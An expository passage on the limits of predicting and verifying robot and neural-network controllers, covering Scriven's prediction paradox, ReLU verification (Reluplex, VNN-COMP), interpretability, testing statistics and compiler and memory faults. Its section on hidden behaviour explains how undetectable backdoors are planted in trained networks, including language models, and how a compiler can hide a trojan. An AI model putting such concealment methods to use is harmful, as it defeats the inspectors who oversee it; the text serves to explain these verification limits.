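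He imagined a person who has all the predictor's information, knows this, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. Suppose the information implies that she will choose tea. She can work out that the predictor expects tea, so she chooses coffee, and the information has implied something false. If all the information is true, it cannot imply which drink she will choose, so the predictor can only guess.

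Scriven anticipated the objection that someone who knew everything about a person would leave that person no choice but to do as predicted. He replied with an experiment. A predictor who knows little about him announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say left or right, so the guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. Since he defied every guess, he has almost certainly defied at least one that an all-knowing predictor would also have made.

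He thought the same argument applied to computers, since it is easy to program a computer to try to falsify predictions about it. He concluded that either determinism is false or it does not imply that everything is predictable in principle, and he preferred the second option. In his view, determinism means that people can explain a choice afterwards by exact laws, even if nobody could have predicted it.

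In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the chooser can both do enough calculation to finish. They saw no reason to accept Scriven's assumption, because the predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including her attempt to work out the prediction, while she has to work out what the predictor will conclude, including the predictor's calculations about her.

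The assumption could fail if the predictor finishes only when he can do more steps of calculation than the chooser, and she finishes only when she can do more than him. Then they can't both finish. If he can do more, he reaches a prediction that she can't work out in time to defy, so his prediction can be correct. If she can do more, he fails, but a faster predictor might have succeeded.

Scriven's argument then shows that for every predictor, there could be a chooser who defeats that predictor. Scriven wanted to show the stronger claim that a single chooser could defeat every predictor. Lewis and Richardson considered giving the chooser unlimited calculation, but a predictor could have it too. The two would then calculate forever unless Scriven's premise was true after all, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

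Their objection does not help anyone who announces predictions to the contrary robot, because the robot only has to hear one word and turn the other way. Rummens and Cuypers use this version of the problem. They fix a time at which the predictor must write down its answer, and leave the other party enough time to read it and react. The predictor can have any amount of computing power. If it works out that announcing "left" would make the robot turn right, it can announce "right" instead, but the robot would then turn left.

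### Determinism and free will

A universe is deterministic if its state at one time, together with its laws, fixes everything that happens later. The contrary robot never does what is announced, but this is not evidence against determinism, because its program fixes each turn. If a predictor prints "left" whenever it cannot find a correct answer, the robot turns right. Anyone can work this out in advance, and the predictor can compute it too.

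Rummens and Cuypers explain this by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A predictor outside the universe has no effect on anything inside it. It can work out both what the announcement will be and what the robot will do, and its own prediction can match the robot's action. When the predictor is part of the universe, its prediction is a physical event. Earlier events fix both that prediction and the robot's action, and nothing guarantees that the two will match.

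They think Scriven confused these cases. In a deterministic universe, complete information implies what the chooser will do, even if nobody inside that universe can announce it correctly. They conclude that determinism makes everything predictable from outside the universe, but not from inside it.

Predictors inside the universe can still do well if their predictions barely affect what they predict. Astronomers can ignore their calculations' gravitational effect on Jupiter. The hidden card works for the same reason, since writing on it does not affect the robot in any way that matters. The robot's next turn is therefore unpredictable only to someone whose prediction reaches the robot.

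A robot that can defy predictions made about it doesn't necessarily have free will. Rummens and Cuypers argue that this ability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom, since someone can program a simple machine to defy predictions, and a person may freely do what others expect. If someone predicts that you will help a neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, you are no less free when you help.

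They do conjecture that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear about themselves, meaning that they can fulfil or defy them, even in a deterministic universe. They think this may matter to the debate about free will. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether a person could make it a policy to act against any prediction she hears, and says most people would answer yes. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) disagrees with those who use the paradox to defend free will, and argues that the paradox implies nothing about determinism or the predictability of deterministic systems.

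The contrary robot follows the policy Ismael describes, and its whole program fits in five lines. If the ability to defy an announced prediction were enough for free will, the robot would have free will. A person may have reasons for defying a prediction and may change her mind about it, and those abilities seem more relevant to freedom. But a failed prediction isn't evidence that she has them, because predictions announced to the robot fail in the same way.

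### Keeping the prediction away from the motors

All these contrary machines need to receive a prediction in time to act on it. In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) propose a laboratory experiment in which this could happen. A program predicts which of two detectors a single photon will trigger, and a controller uses the prediction to steer the photon to the other one. The contradiction arises because the prediction controls the result it is about, and it does not depend on quantum randomness.

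One remedy is to block the route by which a prediction about the current run could affect its outcome. The controller can still store a description of itself and use it to set up later runs. However, this prevents the system from using some kinds of prediction to correct itself as it runs.

An inspector can check whether a robot has any route from the prediction to its motors. If it has none, the robot cannot use the prediction to defy it. Some robots need such a route, for instance to slow down when a program predicts a collision. For these robots, the inspector has to treat the prediction like a message from an outside computer and check what the robot does for each possible value.

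### Exclusions that survive being announced

Many exclusions hold whether or not the robot hears them. If an inspector tells the contrary robot that it will never reverse at a junction, it still turns left or right, because its program contains no command to reverse. The inspector only needs to show that *f*(*P*) is never "reverse", whatever *P* is. Announcing the next turn correctly would require a *P* for which *P* = *f*(*P*), and there isn't one.

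Scriven accepted a similar point about people. Nobody can reliably predict which option a well-informed contrapredictive person will choose, but anyone can predict that she will choose one of the options open to her. It may be hard to know all of a person's options, whereas an inspector can often read a robot's options in its program.

A different robot might have an extra line of code that makes it reverse if someone announces that it never will. The inspector's announcement would be false, but the inspector could have found the line by reading the program. The inspector's prediction can also be wrong if it assumes that the robot will hear nothing. The contrary robot never turns right as long as nobody speaks, but telling it "you will turn left" makes that assumption false.

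A program may also need to include a command for an act that is sometimes forbidden. The blue-minimizing robot, for example, could not do its job unless its program included a command to fire. But even if someone gave it a microphone and kept announcing that it was about to fire at a yellow wall, it would not fire unless its camera registered enough blue.

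## Controllers that were trained rather than written

The blue-minimizing robot is easy to inspect because its code checks a condition before running its only command to fire. A trained controller has no such check. Most trained controllers are neural networks, which contain numbers called weights that are set by training. Each node multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks, the nodes are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

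An inspector can print out every weight and still be unable to rule anything out, because no single weight represents the rule "never fire at yellow". A network with an output for the laser computes a number on every cycle, and the laser fires when that number is high enough. To rule out firing at a forbidden target, the inspector has to show that the number stays too low for every input that contains one, and almost any weight may affect it.

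Checking a trained network is hard because of how long it takes, not because of the impossibility theorems. An ordinary network has no loops, so it finishes after a fixed number of steps, and an algorithm can work out for any ReLU network whether an output can exceed a given level.

### A proof about two nodes

Suppose a tiny network sets the forward speed *y* of a cart from two sensor readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both lie between 0 and 1:

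*y* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) − max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The specification is that *y* is never negative, so the cart never reverses. The quickest check is interval arithmetic, which keeps track of only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

- *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first node does too.
- *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second node lies between 0 and 1.
- *y* therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

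This method is sound, so it warns that the cart may reverse, but the warning is a false alarm. For *y* to reach −1, the first node would have to be 0 while the second was 1. That can't happen, because the first is 0 only if both readings are 0, and the second is 1 only if *x*₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule out this combination because it doesn't record that the two nodes share their inputs.

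The inspector can settle the question by splitting it into two cases:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second node passes on *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is never negative.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the second node gives 0, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is never negative either.

These cases cover every input, so the cart never reverses. The first node did not need a split, because its total is never negative.

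Each node whose total can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so *n* such nodes can produce 2ⁿ cases. With 300 nodes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. As with state explosion, the inspector can often, but not always, avoid checking most of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An inspector can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it, but no known method can always quickly find a violation or rule one out.

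Test networks built from logic puzzles show why no known verifier is fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of them. Each input stands for a statement that may be true or false, and the network can produce the forbidden output only if some combination of true and false values solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have searched for a method that is for decades without finding one.

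### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers were exploring whether 45 neural networks, taking up less than 3 megabytes in total, could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speed of each aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

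Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. At first it lets a ReLU's output differ from the value its input implies, then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits on a ReLU, treating the on and off cases separately, only after correcting it five times. It also narrows the range of each value, which often shows that a ReLU is always on or always off. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, this narrowing often settled all the others.

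| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a set level | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| With a large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
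| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found |

The 41 proofs in the second row took about 110 hours and more than 1.5 million splits in total. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already shown. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove the disagreement.

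Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached an answer. This behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. A verifier can find a violation, but people must decide whether the network or the specification is wrong.

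Reluplex rounds its numbers, as most fast software does. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and there were 30 in 2026. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks. Some properties of these networks took days to check in 2017, and the competition now allows less than two minutes for each.

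The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Instead of a lowest and highest number for each node, it works out a lower and an upper limit that depend on the inputs, so it keeps some record of which nodes rise and fall together. For the cart, the second node is never more than (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1/2, which gives

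*y* ≥ *x*₁/2 + 3*x*₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is never less than −0.5. That is closer to the truth than −1 but still a false alarm, so a tool like α,β-CROWN would split the problem and work out new limits for each part, processing many parts at once on a graphics processor.

The 94% figure applies to the competition's problems, not to networks in general. Researchers, often the makers of the tools, proposed the problems, and the participants voted on which to include in the main track. Some proposers removed easy problems, and others shrank their networks to make them manageable.

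Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave only one such answer, but Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

### How large a network can be

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and puts out commands for a robot. OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, which are mostly weights. The competition's networks are much smaller:

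| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million |
| OpenVLA, for comparison | about 7 billion |

OpenVLA is about 50 times as large as VGG16, the largest network in the competition. It is about 90,000 times as large as the vision transformers, which are a fairer comparison because VLAs are also built around transformers. These vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer attention heads than usual, and they replace one of the usual operations with a simpler one. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

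A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems are easier because they let just one of an image's 150,528 values change, so most of the network's nodes barely change. A tool called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, by rewriting nodes that were always on or always off so that they can switch. Two controllers can therefore behave identically even though only one is practical to inspect.

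These results show that an inspector cannot expect today's tools to verify much about a 7-billion-parameter model, but they do not prove that verifying a property of one will always be impossible.

### Writing "a child" in pixels

Even with faster tools, an inspector cannot prove a property that nobody can specify. The ACAS Xu networks take in distances and angles, so "an intruder directly ahead" is a simple range of numbers, but a household robot's camera supplies the brightness of each pixel. To prove that the robot never swings its arm towards a child, the inspector would need a formula that picks out every image with a child in it, including children in costume or mostly hidden behind a sofa. That formula would be a perfect child detector. An engineer could train a second network to detect children, but the proof would then cover only the children that this network detects.

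Instead, researchers usually verify a property they can write down. They take an image that the network classifies correctly, let every pixel change slightly, and try to prove that the classification stays the same. For the vision transformers in the competition, each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof doesn't cover images that differ by more than that from the ones the researchers chose.

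One set of problems is about recognising objects from an indoor robot's camera. According to Ladner and colleagues, the network has to give the same answer when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot rolling at 0.5 m/s covers that distance in 20 millionths of a second.

Making a classifier robust even to small changes can also reduce its accuracy. Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easier to verify. For changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel, the classifier with the most proven answers got 57% of unaltered images right, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of images that it would still be right after any such change.

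Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one of the competition's problems, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Researchers attached a generator that produces the camera view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two that represent the surroundings. The verifier can then check ranges of those four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The resulting proof covers only views that the generator can produce, so it may not apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator never learned to produce snow.

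### The network and the world around it

Even a correct proof about a network may not rule out an accident, because the network's output changes its next input. Suppose a proof shows that a network never points a cart more than 5 degrees from the direction of a corridor. A cart that holds a 5-degree angle for 10 metres drifts 0.87 metres sideways, which may take it into the wall. To rule this out, the inspector needs to know how the network's output changes as the wall gets closer and how the cart moves in response.

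Engineers call a check of the network alone open-loop, and a check of the network together with the system it controls closed-loop. One group of competition problems, called cersyve, is closed-loop. Each network contains a controller, a model of how the system moves and a trained "safety certificate" that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that no state marked safe breaks the rules and that each leads to another state marked safe. The certificate then provides an invariant, like the condition that a wheeled robot always has room to brake, but this one was learned in training.

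The systems in these problems have only two to six state variables, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. A proof about a kitchen robot would need a model of the kitchen and the people in it. As with the braking robot on a wet floor, the proof would apply only if the real kitchen behaved like the model.

### Looking for features inside robot models

Even if nobody can prove what a VLA will do, an inspector might hope to find out how it makes decisions. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something people recognise, such as speed or the position of a cup. A linear probe tests whether some weighted sum of the network's internal values tracks a quantity the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe those values using a few features at a time from a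 long list.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls interpretability for VLAs "significantly underexplored" but describes several early results. One study made a robot move faster or higher by adding to particular patterns inside the model. Another used linear probes on OpenVLA to recover where objects were in relation to each other and where the robot was about to move. A third trained sparse autoencoders on the model π0.5, sorted the features by how general they seemed, and tested them by strengthening or removing them. *Observing and Controlling Features* chooses its features in advance to compare its readings from the model with known correct values.

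Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, start from events in recordings of the robot's behaviour and score each feature by how well it matches them. They caution that a robot may complete a task without learning anything that carries over to other tasks, so its features may not correspond to neat human concepts.

Understanding a feature completely may not be enough to rule out a behaviour. In the cart's network, for example, a researcher could discover that the second node measures how far *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂ and that it slows the cart down. This doesn't show whether the node can slow the cart so much that it reverses, which depends on how large the first node's value is at the same time, for every possible input.

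Changing a feature by hand can also mislead. If both readings are 0 and the researcher sets the second node to 1, *y* becomes −1 and the cart reverses. The second node reaches 1 for some inputs, but never while the first is 0, so no pair of sensor readings would make the cart reverse.

The same gap exists in a large model. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that becomes active near people and slows the arm. The feature may stay inactive for a child in a dinosaur costume, or another part of the model may override it. Failing to find a feature for a dangerous behaviour is even weaker evidence, since the method may have missed it. To rule out fast movement near people, someone would have to prove that the feature is active whenever a person is near and that the arm cannot move fast while it is. That proof would again face the verification problem and the lack of a formula for "a person".

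### Behaviour that a trainer has hidden

So far the difficulty has come from size and complexity, but someone may also try to deceive the inspector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way of changing the classifier's answer. Using a secret key, it can change any input very slightly and get a different answer. To everyone else, the classifier appears to work normally.

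Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, and any input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the company wants. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient method can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ unless it has the key. However, someone who reads the altered classifier may notice the signature check.

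The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a training method that produces a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden node computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The method sets the hidden weights at random and trains only the output layer.

The dishonest company runs this method exactly as the customer asked but tampers with the random numbers. It picks hidden weights that look random but have a secret pattern, so that adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every node and therefore the classifier's answer.

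Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, but there they assume instead that it is hard to find a certain kind of hidden pattern in random data.

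This also limits sound methods. A sound method that checks whether small changes to the input can alter a network's answer must not approve any of the backdoored networks, because for any input, some small change alters their answer. If the method is also efficient, it cannot distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones, so it can approve almost none of the honest networks either, even if training made them perfectly robust.

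Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept. Developers usually go on to adjust all of a network's weights by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors, and the theorem does not show that the backdoor would survive this. The signature-based backdoor can survive it. No one has proved that an equally undetectable backdoor could be hidden in a VLA by ordinary training, but an inspector who finds nothing in the weights cannot treat that as proof that there is no backdoor.

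Later researchers have extended the theorem and looked for ways around it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of undetectability in deeper networks. It also notes that an earlier extension to a class of language models depends on cryptographic tools that are still far too slow for practical use.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but is wrong for 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the customer picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. Each question on its own looks random, so nobody can arrange for this particular *x* and *y* to trigger an error. Repeating this and taking the most common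 answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

The approach works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser and Shafer's group proved that it works for several kinds of structure, including when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. The right motor command for a camera image is unlikely to be that regular.

Kaneko (2026) replied in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor reaches a network only through the labels of its training examples, an inspector with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn what triggers it. The attacker relied on a training procedure to learn the trigger from examples, and the inspector can run the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from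 an inspector with such examples.

This does not contradict the 2022 theorem, because the backdoors in that theorem enter through the random numbers or the weights. It also helps only an inspector who already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, so someone who only suspects a backdoor would have to find such inputs first.

### What 3,000 trials can show

Testing avoids some of these problems. A tester can use a child-sized dummy instead of a formula for "a child", and a test of the whole robot includes the camera, the motors and the floor as well as the network. Unlike a proof, though, testing covers only a sample of cases. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1969 that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

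It can still support a claim about how often failures happen. If a robot failed in one trial out of 1,000, the chance that it would get through 3,000 independent trials without failing would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497

or just under 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, *n* trials without a failure support a rate below about 3/*n*. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

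A failure rate of 0.1% may still be far too high. A robot that hands out 200 cups of tea a day and scalds someone once in every 1,000 cups would hurt somebody every five days on average. A tester would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in a billion.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and conditions in use are like those in the test. If the tester rolls the same dummy past the robot 3,000 times in the same light, the result shows little about other children or about the same room at dusk. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of these had been independent and free of failures, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about two in a million for encounters like the simulated ones.

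This kind of testing can't be relied on to find a backdoor, because the inputs that trigger it almost never turn up by chance. The robot could pass every trial, and someone with the key could still make it fail whenever they liked, however low its failure rate on ordinary inputs.

### Learning after the inspection

A proof about a network applies only to the weights used in the proof. In the cart's network, the output layer multiplies the second node by −1. Suppose the cart keeps learning after it leaves the factory, and this weight drifts to −1.1. When *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, both nodes equal 1, so *y* = 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and the cart reverses. This 10% change makes the exclusion false, although the proof is still correct for the original weights.

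The test results do not carry over either, because the 3,000 trials measured how often the old network failed. The new network may well be better on average, which is usually the goal of learning, but it may fail in situations that the old one handled.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the weights and repeat the inspection after every update. An inspector can sometimes do better by proving a result for a range of weights. With the cart's other weights fixed, *y* never goes below zero as long as the weight on the second node stays between −1 and 0, so the cart can keep learning within that range. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can analyse networks whose weights vary in this way. Designers can also let the network learn freely and enclose it in a small, checked controller that does not learn.

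## What an inspection can miss: readers, tools and assumptions

Even after checking a small controller's program, an inspector can be wrong about the machine that runs it. The delivery cart's program, for example, opens the lid only if someone has pressed the button and the variable *moving* is false, so an inspector can conclude that the lid never opens while the cart is moving. That conclusion holds for the real cart only if the inspector read the program correctly, the cart runs a faithful translation of it, the memory keeps the values the program stores, and the speed sensor detects every movement.

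### How many faults readers find

In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. Some tested the program and others met to read through it. They found 5.1 errors on average, about a third of the total, and the results ranged from one to nine. Reading was about as effective as testing. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings got the best results for the cost.

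Michael Fagan, who developed formal code inspections at IBM, reported a much higher figure in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), with inspections catching 82% of the errors found during one program's development. In these inspections, a small team studies the material beforehand and then goes through it together in a meeting. The 82% doesn't account for errors that nobody found, so the true share was probably lower.

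Readers also miss faults that an attacker could use. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not reliably better.

More readers catch more errors, though not as many as a simple calculation would suggest. If each reader had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing any given error, two would catch 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of the errors and ten would catch 98%. But some errors are hard for everyone to see, so ten readers may all miss the same one.

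These experiments asked people to find whatever was wrong. Someone checking an exclusion has a narrower job, such as finding every command that can open the cart's lid, and should do better at it. But an inspector who finds 14 of 15 such commands still reaches a false conclusion, even though finding 14 of 15 errors would be a very good result in an experiment.

### Watching a robot with its plan on display

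Designers can make a robot easier to understand by displaying its decisions as it makes them. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested this in *Improving Robot Transparency* with R5, a small wheeled robot that explores a room, avoids obstacles and looks for people. R5 follows a written plan, which their software draws as a tree, highlighting each part as the robot uses it.

In an online experiment, 22 people watched a video of the robot alone and 23 watched it alongside the display. The researchers scored each person's account of what the robot was doing on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. In a second experiment, visitors to a science centre watched the real robot, and again the display substantially improved their understanding.

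In the online experiment, the display unexpectedly made people more likely to think that the robot was "thinking". About 65% of those who saw it thought so, compared with 36% of those who didn't, although the two groups rated the robot's intelligence about the same.

The samples were small, but the difference in scores is large enough to take seriously. Even with the display, the average viewer got little more than half the marks. The display highlights only the active parts of the plan. A part that would make the robot ram a door isn't highlighted until something triggers it, so someone would have to study the whole plan to rule out ramming.

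### When the compiler is dishonest

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a processor runs. Inspectors usually read the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading it may not be enough.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The password program's source code is unchanged, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the alteration. So the attacker adds a second one. Compilers are programs too, and people usually translate a new version of a compiler with the old one. The altered compiler recognises its own source code and adds both alterations to the new version.

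The attacker can now delete both tricks from the source code. Nothing an inspector would normally read shows them, but every new version of the compiler built with the corrupt one still contains them. The corrupt compiler could recognise the cart's program and leave out the words "and not moving". An inspector could read the machine code instead, but that is much harder. Thompson also pointed out that an attacker could hide similar tricks in other tools, or even in the processor's built-in instructions.

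Reproducible builds are a partial answer. Developers remove anything that makes the translation vary, such as the date that many tools insert, so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Several people then translate the source code on their own machines and compare the results with the file that the manufacturer ships. If an intruder has tampered with the manufacturer's machine, the files will differ. Intruders did this to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, replacing one source file with their own while the company's system was building its product.

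If everyone uses the same corrupt compiler, though, their files will match and all be corrupt. David Wheeler proposed a remedy called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and its builds are reproducible, the final file should be identical to it. The test will fail to detect a corrupt compiler only if the unrelated compiler contains a matching trick.

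Compilers also introduce errors by accident. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs that the developers had not known about. Every compiler they tested sometimes mistranslated a valid program without warning. But after about six years of processor time, they found no mistranslations caused by the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness.

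### Faults in memory

Even a perfectly translated program runs on hardware that stores each bit as a small electric charge or the state of a few transistors. A particle from a cosmic ray can flip a bit, and so can a worn or badly made chip.

While the cart is moving, its program stores *moving* as 1. If that bit flips to 0 just before the program checks it, the lid will open when someone presses the button. The program recalculates *moving* on every cycle, so this error lasts a fraction of a second. A flipped bit in a stored setting lasts longer. If the blue-minimizing robot's threshold is 200, or 11001000 in binary, flipping the leftmost bit changes it to 72, and the robot fires at things that are barely blue until someone reloads the program.

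Memory errors are fairly common across large groups of machines. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) studied Google's servers over two and a half years and found that more than 8% of memory modules had at least one error a year. Those servers used error-correcting memory, which a cheap robot may not have. This memory stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flipped bit and usually detect two.

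Programs can cause such errors too. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim and colleagues (2014) showed that repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and they caused errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. So even if an inspector shows that a program never writes to the threshold, the program might still be able to change it.

### Fetzer and his critics

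In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove, even in principle, that a program will perform correctly on a physical machine. He based this on the difference between programs and the hardware that runs them.

Fetzer argued that a proof's conclusion is only as certain as its premises. If a program runs on an abstract machine, which never malfunctions, the premises are true by definition. If it runs on a physical computer, the premises include claims about how its chips behave. People know those claims only from experience, which can't show that a chip will never fail. Fetzer concluded that "program verification" confuses algorithms with the computers that run them. People can prove theorems about an algorithm, but they have to test what a computer does when it runs one.

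He was arguing against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program could, in principle, be worked out from its text by deduction alone.

Ten computer scientists replied in a letter to the journal, among them Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25 accidents. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said it misrepresented the aims of their field, since people who verify programs know that hardware can fail and do not promise that it won't. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He thought Fetzer had described a general feature of applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold also relies on claims about steel that no calculation can prove, but the calculation is still useful.

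Fetzer was right that no theorem guarantees what a physical robot will do. But his argument does not refute exclusions, because they are claims made under stated assumptions. A proof about the cart's program removes one source of doubt and leaves others, such as the memory and the sensor, which engineers can test separately. Its practical value depends on how often robots fail from causes the proof rules out and how often from other causes.

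### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that came with proofs of correctness. A distributed system is a set of programs on several computers that work together over a network, for example to keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

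| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools that checked the proof | 2 |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings, and none was a mistake in the protocols that the proofs covered. One system's proof, for instance, relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but the network service it used can deliver duplicates. A bug in a specification is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds and the program does what the specification requires. A bug in a checking tool can be worse, since it may let the tool accept a program that it should reject.

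This supports both sides of the earlier argument. As Fetzer would have expected, the proofs did not guarantee that the systems worked, but they seem to have eliminated the kind of error they were meant to. The remaining bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code, and Fonseca and colleagues built tests for that part that could detect 13 of the 16. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and none was a robot. A robot has more connections to the outside world than a database does, so an inspector has more assumptions of this kind to check.

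### The moon over Greenland

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the moon rising over the horizon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. The system's designers had not thought to allow for the moon.

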